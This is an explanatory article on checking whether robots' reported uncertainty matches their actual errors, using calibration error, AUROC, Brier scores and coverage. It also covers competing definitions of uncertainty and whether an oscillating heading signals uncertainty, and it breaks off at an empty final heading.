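# Whether a robot's reported uncertainty matches its actual error, and how to define an agent's uncertainty

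## What does it mean for a robot's reported uncertainty to match its error?

Autonomous robots often report how uncertain their position or next movement is, or how likely they are to finish a job. The people in charge use these reports to decide when to step in, but the reports help only if they match what happens. Checking this match is a statistical problem that weather forecasters faced well before roboticists did, when predicting the chance of rain.

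A delivery robot might set off across a town with a parcel and message its supervisor, "90% sure I will arrive". The robot is an agent, meaning a system that observes, chooses actions and carries them out without step-by-step human commands. Its policy is the rule or trained model that turns its observations into actions. The supervisor is the person who watches the robot and can stop it, correct it or take over.

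A self-report is any statement of confidence or uncertainty that an agent gives, whether as a number, a region on a map or words. The questionnaire in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) showed people a robot's own estimate that it would succeed "3/5 times, or 60% of the time". In an example from *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, by Norton, Admoni and colleagues, the robot says it is "unlikely to pick up the bin without dropping it". Nobody can check the second report until someone decides how often an "unlikely" event may happen.

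Actual error is the measured difference between what the agent estimated or predicted and what was true. For a position, this is a distance, but a delivery either arrives or doesn't, which makes its error harder to compare with the reported uncertainty.

A single delivery can refute a robot's reported chance of arriving only if the report was 0% or 100%. If the robot reports 90% and arrives, that is weak evidence that 90% was right, because a robot with an even chance would also arrive half the time. The arrival favours 90% over 50% by odds of only 9 to 5. If the robot gets stuck at a kerb, the report may still be correct, since a robot with a 90% chance of arriving fails about one time in ten.

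The usual method is to check a set of forecasts together, as the World Meteorological Organization's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research* describes in its guide to checking forecasts. If the robot reports a 90% chance of success before each of 60 deliveries and the reports are correct, about 54 parcels should arrive. If only 42 do, bad luck is a poor explanation, because a shortfall that large would occur less than once in 50,000 such sets, provided that one delivery does not affect another.

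A robot is calibrated when, among all deliveries with the same reported confidence, the fraction that succeeds equals that confidence. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write this condition as P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every c from 0 to 1, where C is the reported confidence and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An overconfident robot reports less uncertainty than its errors justify, and an underconfident one reports more. Researchers mean different things when they call a robot uncertain, but checking calibration requires only the reports and the outcomes.

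Comparing reported probabilities with how often the robot succeeds judges the reports only as a group. If a robot reports a 60% chance of arriving on each of 40 trips and arrives on 24, its reports match the overall arrival rate. But it could have arrived on all 20 trips on dry days and only 4 of 20 in the rain, in which case every report was far from the arrival rate for that day's conditions. WMO warns that pooling can hide such differences and suggests splitting the cases into similar subsets, as long as each subset has enough cases for a meaningful count.

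### A hundred deliveries

Here is a full record for the delivery robot.

| Report | Deliveries | Arrivals | Success rate | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.00 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and observed success, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = (60/100 × 0.20) + (40/100 × 0.00) = 0.12

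On average, then, the reports differ from the success rates by 12 percentage points. The ECE ignores the direction of the gap. *Blind Spots* (2026), a study in which language models state their chance of success before each computer task, also uses a signed measure, the mean stated confidence minus the mean success rate. For the delivery robot this is 0.78 − 0.66, which is again 0.12, because neither group is underconfident. But if 36 of the 40 parcels in the 60% group had arrived, that group's underconfidence would have cancelled the other group's overconfidence. The signed measure would then be zero, while the ECE would be 0.24.

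A supervisor who can walk alongside only a few deliveries also needs to know which ones are likely to fail. This requires discrimination, which is how well the robot's confidence ranks successes above failures. A common measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half.

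The robot had 66 successes and 34 failures, which makes 66 × 34 = 2,244 possible pairs of one success and one failure. Of the successes, 42 carried a report of 90% and 24 a report of 60%. Of the failures, 18 carried 90% and 16 carried 60%. So:

- the success had the higher confidence in 42 × 16 = 672 pairs
- the two had equal confidence in 42 × 18 + 24 × 16 = 1,140 pairs
- the failure had the higher confidence in the other 24 × 18 = 432 pairs

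The AUROC is (672 + 1,140/2) / 2,244, or about 0.55. Chance is 0.5, so these reports barely help identify the failures.

A second robot also arrives 66 times out of 100, but it reports 66% before every delivery. Its reports form a single group with a gap of zero, so the ECE is zero and the robot is perfectly calibrated by the definition above. But every success ties with every failure, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5, and the supervisor can't use the reports to tell successes from failures any better than chance.

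*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes a method that behaves much like this robot. The paper compares ways of estimating, partway through a run, whether a vision-language-action model (VLA) will succeed. A VLA is a trained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In the simulated tests, one method, called Success Prior, gave every run the success rate of an earlier batch. It had the lowest ECE in the comparison, 0.017, but its AUROC was 0.500. The paper's own method had an ECE of 0.062 and an AUROC of 0.876. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore favor Success Prior, even though it cannot distinguish runs that will succeed from runs that will fail.

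Conversely, a robot's reports can separate successes from failures perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose a robot reports 99% before each of its 66 successes and 98% before each of its 34 failures. Its AUROC is 1, but its ECE, calculated with each reported value in its own bin, is 0.34. A supervisor who took the reports at face value would never intervene, even though every delivery with a 98% report fails.

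The AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so one can often correct their values without changing it. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich had a Sawyer robot arm arrange blocks on a table and estimated its chance of success during the task. They then adjusted the estimates with a fitted curve that preserved their order. The ECE fell from 24.4% to 1.8%, while the AUROC stayed at 0.774.

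An AUROC also depends on which attempts are compared. If a robot attempts both easy and hard tasks, it can get a good score just by being more confident on the easy ones. *CalVLA* (2026) compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, at similar elapsed times. This is a harder test and closer to what a supervisor watching one task needs.

### The Brier score

Some measures respond to calibration and discrimination at once. The oldest in common use comes from a US Weather Bureau meteorologist, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its present form the Brier score is the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0. Lower is better. (Brier summed over "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his numbers are twice as large.)

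When the delivery robot reports 90%, the penalty is 0.1² = 0.01 if it arrives and 0.9² = 0.81 if it fails. When it reports 60%, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 42 × 0.01 + 18 × 0.81 + 24 × 0.16 + 16 × 0.36 = 24.6, so the average over 100 attempts is 0.246. The table compares this average with those of three other robots that also arrive 66 times out of 100.

| Robot | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
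| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports 90% (42 of 60 arrive) or 60% (24 of 40) | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.246 |
| Same robot, with its 90% reports lowered to 70% | 0 | 0.55 | 0.222 |
| Always reports 66% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.224 |
| Reports 90% (54 of 60 arrive) or 30% (12 of 40) | 0 | 0.82 | 0.138 |

The original robot does worse than the one that always reports 66%, because its overconfidence outweighs its small ability to tell good deliveries from bad ones. Without the overconfidence, it does better than that robot by 0.002. The robot in the last row is the best choice, but the ECE does not distinguish it from the two above it.

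Brier showed that a forecaster who gives the same forecast every time scores best by giving the event's overall frequency, and that a forecaster with real skill can beat that score. He also wrote that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not by itself show how useful the forecasts are.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Suppose the real chance of arrival is 70%. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 for a report of 70%, 0.25 for a report of 90%, and 0.30 for a report of 100%.

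Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the score were the distance between report and outcome, without the square, the same robot's expected score would be 0.42 for a report of 70% and 0.30 for a report of 100%. An engineer who tuned a robot to minimize that score would train it to exaggerate its confidence.

The negative log-likelihood, another proper scoring rule, differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident failures. Zollo and Zemel point out that one failed run can add at most 1 to the sum behind the Brier score, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the reported confidence approaches 100%. The logarithmic penalty may be preferable where a single confident failure can break something expensive.

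A low Brier score still needs to be compared with something, because, as WMO notes, the rarer an event is, the easier it is to score well without any skill. For example, a robot that arrives 99 times in 100 and always reports a 99% chance of arriving scores 0.0099.

### Reports about a quantity

The supervisor checks the claim "I am within 10 cm of this point" differently from "I will arrive", because it is about a quantity rather than an event, and someone can measure its error in centimetres in each case.

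Android Developers defines the accuracy of a phone's reported location as a radius at the 68th percentile confidence level. If a robot reports its position in the same way, with a radius of 10 cm, its true position should lie inside the circle about 68 times out of 100. A single error of 14 cm doesn't show that the radius is too small. If the true position lies inside the circle 99 times out of 100, the robot is probably underconfident.

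Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the reported range. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018) says that a 90% interval should contain the true value about 90% of the time. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) builds an interval around every prediction at each of a series of confidence levels from 10% to 100%, then plots the coverage against the confidence level. A calibrated estimator gives a diagonal line. The procedure has to assume a shape for the errors, often the bell curve, so if the line isn't diagonal, the assumed shape may be wrong as well as the width.

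Coverage, like the ECE, doesn't show whether a robot reports more uncertainty when its errors are larger. Suppose a robot always reports a 10 cm radius, but its error is 2 cm in open streets, where it spends 68% of its time, and 3 metres between tall buildings. Its coverage is exactly 68%, yet the circle on the supervisor's map is the same size in both places. *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) points out more generally that a correction fitted to coverage can reach perfect calibration even when the reported uncertainty is statistically independent of the real one. A better check is whether the errors are larger when the robot reports a wider range. Norton and colleagues list a measure of this kind, the correlation between the variance of a model's output and the performance that follows. Navigation engineers use a stricter one, the normalized estimation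 error squared (NEES), which expresses each squared error in units of the uncertainty the robot reported at that moment.

### What small samples do to the ECE

The delivery robot reported only two confidence values, so its reports were easy to group. A real policy may report 0.871 once and never again, which leaves no group of identical reports to count. The standard remedy is to sort the reports into bins, such as 80% to 90%, and compare average confidence with the success rate in each bin. Binning can raise or lower the ECE.

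Binning can hide errors. Suppose a robot reports an 82% chance of success before each of 50 runs and succeeds in 44 (88%), then reports 88% before each of another 50 and succeeds in 41 (82%). The robot is more confident in the runs where it succeeds less often. But if both reports fall in the same bin, the average confidence and the success rate in that bin are both 85%, so the binned expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

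With few runs, the larger danger is that binning produces apparent errors where none exist. If a perfectly calibrated robot reports close to 80% on every run, and 50 of its runs are sorted into ten bins of five, a bin's success rate is 80% only when exactly four of its runs succeed. The average gap is about 0.13, slightly worse than the overconfident delivery robot's. With 500 runs in ten bins of 50, it drops to about 0.045. *V-ECE* (2026) attributes the effect to noise in the estimated success rates, which always counts as distance and so makes the binned ECE positive even for a perfectly calibrated model.

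Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the bias in expected calibration error (ECE) in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, each time with 200 samples and 15 bins of equal width, and the ECE was systematically large. The bias was worst for models with no calibration error. They also found that bins with equal numbers of cases gave better estimates than bins of equal width, and that the best number of bins grows with the sample size.

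*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof that no method can estimate the ECE reliably for every possible pattern of outcomes, however large the sample, without assuming something about that pattern (for instance, that success rates change smoothly with confidence). The paper proposes an alternative measure that doesn't use bins. It sorts the runs by confidence, computes outcome minus confidence for each run, multiplies each result by the next run's, and averages the products. If the reports are calibrated, the products cancel out on average. If the robot is overconfident over some range of confidence, neighbouring runs tend to miss in the same direction, which raises the average above zero.

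This matters more for robots than for image classifiers because every data point is a physical run. Huang and colleagues ran their method on a real arm 48 to 53 times for each of three tasks and got ECEs between 0.05 and 0.16. With so few runs, chance alone can produce values of that size, so the differences between the tasks are weak evidence about calibration. Zollo and Zemel worked in simulation, with 500 trials per set of tasks and 12 bins of equal size. They estimate that the same study on hardware would take thousands of robot executions.

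## What can it mean to say that a robot is uncertain?

Robotics papers use "uncertainty" for at least seven quantities. "The robot is uncertain" can mean that its position estimate is rough or that it may fail to deliver a parcel, and a supervisor would respond differently to each. How the robot computed a reported 90% chance of arriving therefore matters to the supervisor, although an engineer can check such reports just by counting arrivals.

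| Measure | Formula or procedure | What it is uncertainty about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of the position estimate | Covariance matrix P = E[(x − x̂)(x − x̂)ᵀ] | Where the robot is |
| Action entropy | H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a) | Which action the policy will choose next |
| Model disagreement | (1/K) Σ (μₖ − μ̄)² over K trained models | Which output is right, given limited training |
| Predicted spread of outcomes | Simulate many runs and take the variance of the results | How the job will turn out |
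| Probability of success | P(Y = 1), given what the robot has observed | Whether the job will succeed |
| Stated confidence | Ask a model for a number or a phrase | Whatever the question was about |
| Visible hesitation | Record pauses, reversals and jerks | Nothing directly, since it describes motion |

The spread of a robot's position estimate often comes from a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines the robot's motion with its sensor readings. The filter expresses this spread as a covariance matrix, P = E[(x − x̂)(x − x̂)ᵀ], where x is the true position, x̂ is the estimate and E is an average over possible errors. For example, a variance of 0.04 m² along a corridor means a standard deviation of 20 cm. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) presents this matrix as a good example of how robots could report their own limits,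 provided that engineers have tuned the filter correctly and its assumptions fit the real sensor data. Otherwise, the matrix only describes the errors that would occur if the assumptions were true.

Action entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the possible next actions. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) interprets entropy as the average number of bits needed to identify a quantity. Two equally likely actions give 1 bit, four give 2 bits, and a single certain action gives 0. For actions on a continuous scale, such as a speed, *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the entropy of a bell curve, ½ log[(2πe)^d det Σ], where d is the number of dimensions and Σ is the covariance of the actions. This value means little by itself because it depends on the units. In one dimension, a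 standard deviation of 10 cm gives −1.3 bits when measured in metres and 5.4 bits when measured in centimetres.

Uncertainty can also mean disagreement among several trained models about what to do. *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Flögel, Gómez Villafañe et al., 2024) simulates a robot that drives among pedestrians. Its network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for the next change of heading and for the speed. The paper obtains 20 versions of the network, either by training 20 copies separately or by switching off random neurons in one copy, and measures their disagreement as the variance of the 20 means. If all 20 versions output the same 10° turn, the disagreement is zero, even if the turn leads into a wall.

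The spread of a robot's possible outcomes is different from its probability of success, though the two are easy to confuse. If simulated deliveries take from 10 to 40 minutes and the customer allows an hour, the spread is wide but every simulated delivery succeeds. A robot with a 2% chance of arriving will almost certainly fail, so its outcome is very predictable (its entropy is only 0.14 bits), yet a supervisor would call its confidence low and step in.

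Stated confidence depends on the wording of the question. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) prompts a model to give each possible robot behaviour a likelihood "representing your own uncertainty". The scores must sum to 1, and none may be exactly 0 or 1. They rate how well each behaviour fits the user's instruction, so a score of 0.98 does not estimate the robot's chance of carrying out the behaviour successfully.

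Someone watching a robot may judge its uncertainty by its movement, such as a pause at a junction or a heading that swings left and right. Some of the methods compared in *SentryVLA* (2026) automate this judgement by detecting abrupt changes in the position, velocity and acceleration of the robot's predicted actions. Further evidence is needed to show that such changes reflect uncertainty.

### Lack of knowledge and chance

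Researchers also sort uncertainty by its cause. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty from chance in the world. Simula's *UncerTax*, a catalogue of uncertainties in robots, gives the examples of an incomplete map (epistemic) and sensor noise (aleatoric).

Suppose the delivery robot's route passes through a gate that has a 50% chance of being open today. Perhaps a caretaker opens it on half of all days, in no pattern, and the robot's model has that frequency right. Or perhaps the gate is either always open or always locked, and the robot has never been there. The entropy is 1 bit in both cases. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, discuss a common formula for telling such cases apart:

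total entropy = average entropy within each plausible model + disagreement between the models

The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty and the second is epistemic uncertainty. The caretaker's gate has one plausible model, which gives 1 = 1 + 0. The unvisited gate has two, which predict opposite states with certainty, giving 1 = 0 + 1. A single visit permanently resolves the uncertainty about the unvisited gate, but even after a hundred visits to the caretaker's gate, the odds for its state tomorrow are still 50/50.

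Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the choice of model. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, even though people often call it irreducible. If the caretaker opens the gate whenever a lorry is due, a robot with the lorry timetable can predict when the gate will open. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a similar dispute about the error that remains when fitting a straight line to curved data, however much data one collects. Some researchers call that error aleatoric because no straight line could remove it, and others call it epistemic because a curve could.

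Kirchhof and colleagues show that definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other in a case like the unvisited gate. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum there if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of plausible models, because only two are left. Others define it by distance from the training data, which makes it depend on how much data the learner had near this case.

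The two kinds are also hard to measure separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments with many estimation methods in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Flögel and colleagues treat the disagreement among their 20 versions as epistemic and the average of the predicted variances, (1/20) Σ σₖ², as aleatoric. They conclude that switching off random neurons can separate the two, but their figures support this only in part. When they added noise to the robot's observations to raise its aleatoric uncertainty, the epistemic estimate for heading rose about 3.5 times as fast as the aleatoric one, relative to their starting values. They attribute this to every disturbed scene also being partly new to the policy, which had trained with a single pedestrian.

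### A fork and a mistaken corridor

Suppose a robot reaches a fork where both corridors lead to the goal, and its policy picks each with probability one half. The action entropy is −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. But if the robot reaches the goal 99 times in 100 whichever corridor it takes, the entropy of the outcome is only 0.08 bits.

Lu and colleagues call the uncertainty about the turn algorithmic, rather than epistemic or aleatoric, because it comes from random numbers that the agent itself generates. An engineer could remove it by programming the robot to always turn left, but the robot would not arrive any more often.

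Real policies face such choices too. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that a robot may avoid an obstacle on the left or the right, so the variance of its sampled actions is a poor measure of uncertainty. At the fork, the variance would depend on the angle between the corridors, which has nothing to do with success. The paper uses entropy instead because such choices are usually between a few distinct options. The entropy over the two turns doesn't depend on the angle, but it is still a full bit.

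*Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a robot must put two moka pots on a stove and can start with either. The entropy of its sampled actions was much higher than in other tasks, while the spread around the selected trajectory changed only modestly. The robot uses a measure like these to decide how many actions to carry out before it plans again. When it used the spread instead of the entropy, it planned 14.7% less often and had the same 75% success rate, which suggests that much of the extra entropy came from the harmless choice of which pot to move first.

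Some researchers want this kind of entropy. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures useful variety as the entropy of the order in which a robot stacks two cubes, counting only successful runs. It multiplies this entropy by the success rate, because a policy can vary its order and still fail often.

Suppose two corridors look alike, and the robot is in one while its position estimate places it in the other, 12 m away. It drives on without hesitating. The table compares this robot with the one at the fork, using invented but plausible numbers.

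| | Fork | Mistaken corridor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action entropy | 1 bit | 0.1 bits |
| Reported standard deviation of position | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| Actual position error | 4 cm | 12 m |
| Predicted chance of success | 99% | 99% |
| Actual chance of success | 99% | Close to 0 |

If uncertainty is measured by action entropy, the robot at the fork is the uncertain one, but the supervisor needs to stop the other robot, whose squared position error is 57,600 times the variance it reported. Comparing several trained models may not reveal this error, because models given the same wrong position can all choose the same wrong turn. A filter that gave each corridor half the probability would report a standard deviation of about 6 m, which would at least warn the supervisor.

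Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that when an agent runs on a language model, unreliable tools and changing environments add uncertainty that nobody can estimate by examining the model alone. Flögel and colleagues found that as their simulated robot came close to a person, uncertainty rose in the part of the network that processes observations, while the uncertainty of the robot's actions stayed low.

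*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes starting from the decision someone has to make and the loss that may follow. A supervisor deciding whether to stop the robot needs to know how likely it is to fail, whichever of two corridors it randomly picks. But a cleaner about to mop one of those corridors needs to know which way the robot will turn, and action entropy is a good measure of how uncertain that is.

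### Execution certainty

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, turned the spread of an agent's actions into a tool for explaining what it has learned. They call the measure execution certainty and compute it by counting. For each state, meaning a situation as the agent observes it, they divide the number of times the agent took each action by the number of visits. The evenness of these fractions is

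ξ = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N

where N is the number of available actions. Evenness is 0 if the agent has always done the same thing in that state and 1 if it has used all the actions equally. The agents in the study played Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a road and a river by moving north, south, east or west. If an agent visits a state 100 times and moves north 97 times and once in each other direction, the evenness is 0.12.

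Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that high evenness marks situations where the agent could ask for help or needs more training. But if the frog at the fork moves east half the time and west half the time, and both ways are safe, the evenness is 0.5 and the frog needs no help. The score also depends on actions the agent never takes. With eight possible moves instead of four, the same behaviour would score 0.33.

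Counts of an agent's past choices are useful for estimating its uncertainty because they can preserve traces of situations that were hard to learn, which the final policy may no longer show. But counts from training reflect deliberate exploration as well as difficulty. The Frogger agents chose more randomly early in training, so a state an agent met mainly in its first games may look uncertain for that reason alone.

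Evenness also doesn't measure whether the choices work. In the test games after training, the agents took the action with the highest estimated value, so evenness computed from those games would be close to zero almost everywhere, and the agents would count as certain. Yet the best of the three agents lost 2,395 lives in the river over 2,000 games. An agent perceives only one feature in each direction, and a jump towards a visible log can still end in the water. Another agent, trained with a much larger penalty for drowning, never drowned but also never got past the first level.

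### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, ask what a supervisor needs to know before trusting a robot with a job. In their main example, an autonomous truck carries doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. Roadside sensors give clues to the gang's location, and a human dispatcher decides whether to send the truck. Their framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, divides the truck's competence into five factors:

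- **Alignment with user intent:** has the system translated the dispatcher's wishes into the right goals?
- **Model and data validity:** do its models of the roads, the truck and the gang match reality well enough?
- **Solver quality:** does the planning algorithm find a good enough plan under those models?
- **Outcome assessment:** if the truck follows the plan, how favourable are the likely results?
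- **Past experience:** how did this truck, or others like it, do on similar jobs?

A single confidence score would hide the differences between these factors. For example, a truck that has exactly the right goals but has never tried the job should score high on intent and low on experience. A tighter deadline should lower the outcome assessment.

To compute the outcome assessment, the system simulates the delivery many times with its own model and plan. It adds up the rewards in each run, with a bonus for reaching the goal, a penalty for capture and a smaller penalty for each step on the road. The dispatcher sets a minimum acceptable total, z*. The system then averages two amounts over all runs: U, by which the total exceeds z* (zero if it falls short), and L, by which it falls short (zero if it doesn't). In its simplest form, the score is

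outcome score = (U − L) / (U + L)

and runs from −1 to 1.

In one of the paper's examples, the total is equally likely to be 25 or −5. With the threshold z* at 0, U is 12.5 and L is 2.5, so the score is 0.67. A dispatcher could misread this as a 67% chance of success, but the chance of beating the threshold is 50%. If the dispatcher raises z* to 20, the score drops to −0.67, although the chance is still 50%. The score also doesn't reflect some differences in spread. With z* at 0, an equal chance of gaining or losing 1 point scores zero, and so does an equal chance of gaining or losing 100.

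In one set of 10,000 simulated runs, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck reached its goal, so the score was negative. The truck was following the best possible plan, so the score was low because the job was hard. A poor plan can also lower the score. On an easier road network, a planner that had not converged produced totals below zero in every run, so the score was −1. The score correctly predicted that plan's results, but a dispatcher might have blamed the roads. Israelsen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting solver quality alongside the outcome assessment.

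Solver quality compares the simulated rewards of the truck's planner with those of a trusted planner that uses more computing power. The score runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means the two planners do equally well. Running the trusted planner on every new job would take too long, so the team trained neural networks on 341 random road networks to predict its results.

In one test, a planner that searched 9 moves ahead did well on a map with 13 intersections, but planners with similar search depths did badly on a map with 45. On the larger map, a planner that searched only one move ahead scored 0.83. The paper's tentative explanation is that planners with a medium search depth predicted enough danger to make the truck hesitate, which lost it points for waiting. If so, the trucks that hesitated were the ones whose planners searched further ahead, so hesitation was a poor sign of ignorance.

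Israelsen and colleagues compute only two of the five factors, outcome assessment and solver quality. In a user study that Israelsen and Ahmed summarize, people who saw these scores made better dispatch decisions, but both scores are calculated as if the model of the world were correct. The team proposes testing the model against records of past runs, but a truck on its first trip through a new road network has no such records. For user intent, they know of no technique that can check whether a model can represent everything the user cares about.

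The robot in the mistaken corridor would therefore simulate its deliveries from the wrong starting point, and its outcome score could be close to 1. Israelsen and colleagues describe related work in which a robot repeats the outcome assessment when its observations become too improbable under its model. This could reveal the mistake at the first door that isn't on the map, but not while the two corridors look the same to the robot's sensors.

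## Does an oscillating heading show that a robot is uncertain?

An oscillating heading does not by itself show that a robot is uncertain. A robot's heading, the direction in which it points or travels, can oscillate while its map, position and route are all correct, so a supervisor who sees the delivery robot swing left and right at a junction will often be wrong to conclude that it is unsure which way to go. A badly lost robot can also drive in a straight line. Oscillation is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for uncertainty, but it can still be evidence of it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the robot oscillates for other reasons and on what counts as oscillation.

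### Counting reversals

Car researchers have a precise rule for a similar movement, the back-and-forth turning of a steering wheel. Markkula and Engström (2006), in *A Steering Wheel Reversal Rate Metric*, developed it to measure how distraction affects drivers, and Markkula, in *Steering wheel reversal rate metric implementation*, notes that the Society of Automotive Engineers made it a standard in 2015. Applied to a robot's heading, it would work like this:

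1. Smooth the signal with a low-pass filter, which removes fast jitter.
2. Find every point where the heading comes to rest or turns back.
3. Count each swing between two such points that is at least as large as a chosen angle, the gap size. A smaller wobble along the way doesn't end the swing.
4. Divide the count by the length of the recording.

Suppose the delivery robot's heading turns back or rests at 0°, 4°, 1°, 6°, −2° and 3°, at intervals of two seconds.

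| Gap size | Reversals in 10 seconds | Swings that count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3° | 5 | All of them |
| 5° | 3 | 0° to 6°, 6° to −2°, −2° to 3° |
| 8° | 1 | 6° to −2° |

If "oscillating" means at least three reversals in 10 seconds, the robot counts as oscillating with a gap size of 3° or 5° but not with 8°. The window matters too. Only two of these swings fit in 4 seconds, so a rule that required three reversals in that time would never flag this robot. If the robot logged its heading only once every 4 seconds, the log would show 0°, 1°, −2°, with no 5° reversal. If it logged very fast, sensor jitter would count as reversals unless the filter removed it.

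Some published rules depend less obviously on the recording rate. *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts*, a study of people walking through a virtual environment, counts a person as looking around if they have halted and are turning by more than 10° per frame. That threshold is 100° per second at 10 frames per second, but 600° per second at 60 frames per second.

Markkula and Engström tested eight gap sizes, from 0.1° to 10°, on recordings from two driving simulators and a real motorway, and found that the best size depended on the task. Drivers who kept looking away at a touch screen made abrupt corrections of 2° to 6°, which gap sizes of 2° to 4° detected best on straight roads. Drivers who had to keep track of a series of sounds made tiny corrections, mostly under 1°, which gap sizes of 0.1° and 0.5° detected best. Both tasks raised the reversal rate. But in earlier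 experiments that they cite, looking away made cars wander more in their lane, while purely mental tasks made them wander less. A higher reversal rate can therefore accompany either worse or better control.

One planner for the Robot Operating System (ROS) includes an oscillation detector by Rösmann (2016), in *recovery_behaviors.cpp*. It flags a robot when its average forward speed and average turning speed are both close to zero and its turning direction has changed more than once in the window. ROS documentation describes the target as a robot that "frequently switches between left/right/forward/backwards". The detector sets no minimum angle, so swings of 1° and 40° can both count. It doesn't flag a robot that weaves down a corridor at full speed, because the average forward speed is too high. *OscillationCritic*, in the Nav2 navigation package, resets its check by default once the robot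 has moved 5 cm or turned 0.2 radians (about 11°). Both rules are meant to stop a robot from shuttling back and forth, and neither uses any estimate the robot has made of its own chances or error.

### Why the sign is plausible

Many robots replan several times a second, and they can switch back and forth between two routes of nearly equal value. Suppose one route takes 100 seconds and the other 101. The robot estimates both times five times a second, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 second. The slower route then looks faster in about 24% of the plans. The choice changes from one plan to the next about 36% of the time, which is nearly two changes of direction every second. If the slower route took 110 seconds, the robot would practically never switch.

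In this case the reversals do reflect uncertainty about which route is faster. But a wrong choice adds one second to the trip, and the robot will arrive either way, so the supervisor's only worry is the time it loses switching between routes.

Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, calls this behaviour action flip-flop and illustrates it with simple grid worlds. The causes he lists include small drifts in the estimated cost of a cell, shifts in how heavily the robot weighs risk against energy, the order in which the planner stores equal options, and rounding. When two corridors have exactly the same cost, rounding alone can make the first step alternate between right and up, even though the world hasn't changed and the robot has nothing left to find out. These illustrations show that flip-flop can happen, but not how often real robots do it.

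Psychologists have more direct evidence, from rats. *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* recounts how Tolman watched rats choose between a black door, which led to a reward, and a white one, which did not. The rats turned their heads from door to door, more and more often early in training and then less as their performance settled. The name for this is vicarious trial and error. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, found that rats with an intact hippocampus did it more before they had located a reward than on repeated trials afterwards. In *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, the animals did it more in eight of their first ten laps than after lap 50. (The abstract originally had the trend at this choice point backwards, which Hasz and Redish (2018) put right in *Corrigendum*.)

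*Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* reports similar behavior in people, who pause longer, rotate farther and change direction more when an offer is close to the limit of what they would accept. They also do this when they turn down an offer they would normally value, which looks more like reluctance than ignorance.

*Uncertainty promotes information-seeking actions, but what information?* (Keller, Taylor and Brunyé, 2020) describes an experiment that recorded people's headings continuously in a virtual environment. The more widely people looked around on the way into an intersection, as measured by the entropy of their headings, the less efficient their paths were. This links looking around to poor navigation, and inferring uncertainty from it is a reasonable interpretation. Heading entropy also differs from a count of reversals, because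 someone who turns slowly through a full circle has high heading entropy but no reversals. *Curiosity shapes spatial exploration and cognitive map formation in humans* uses the same kind of entropy to measure how broadly people explore a room with their eyes.

The rat experiments are the strongest of these because the researchers controlled what the animals could have learned. The same rat turned its head more before it found the food than afterwards. It is harder to infer uncertainty from a robot's oscillating heading, because its steering system can produce the same movement when there is no choice to make.

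### Oscillation without uncertainty

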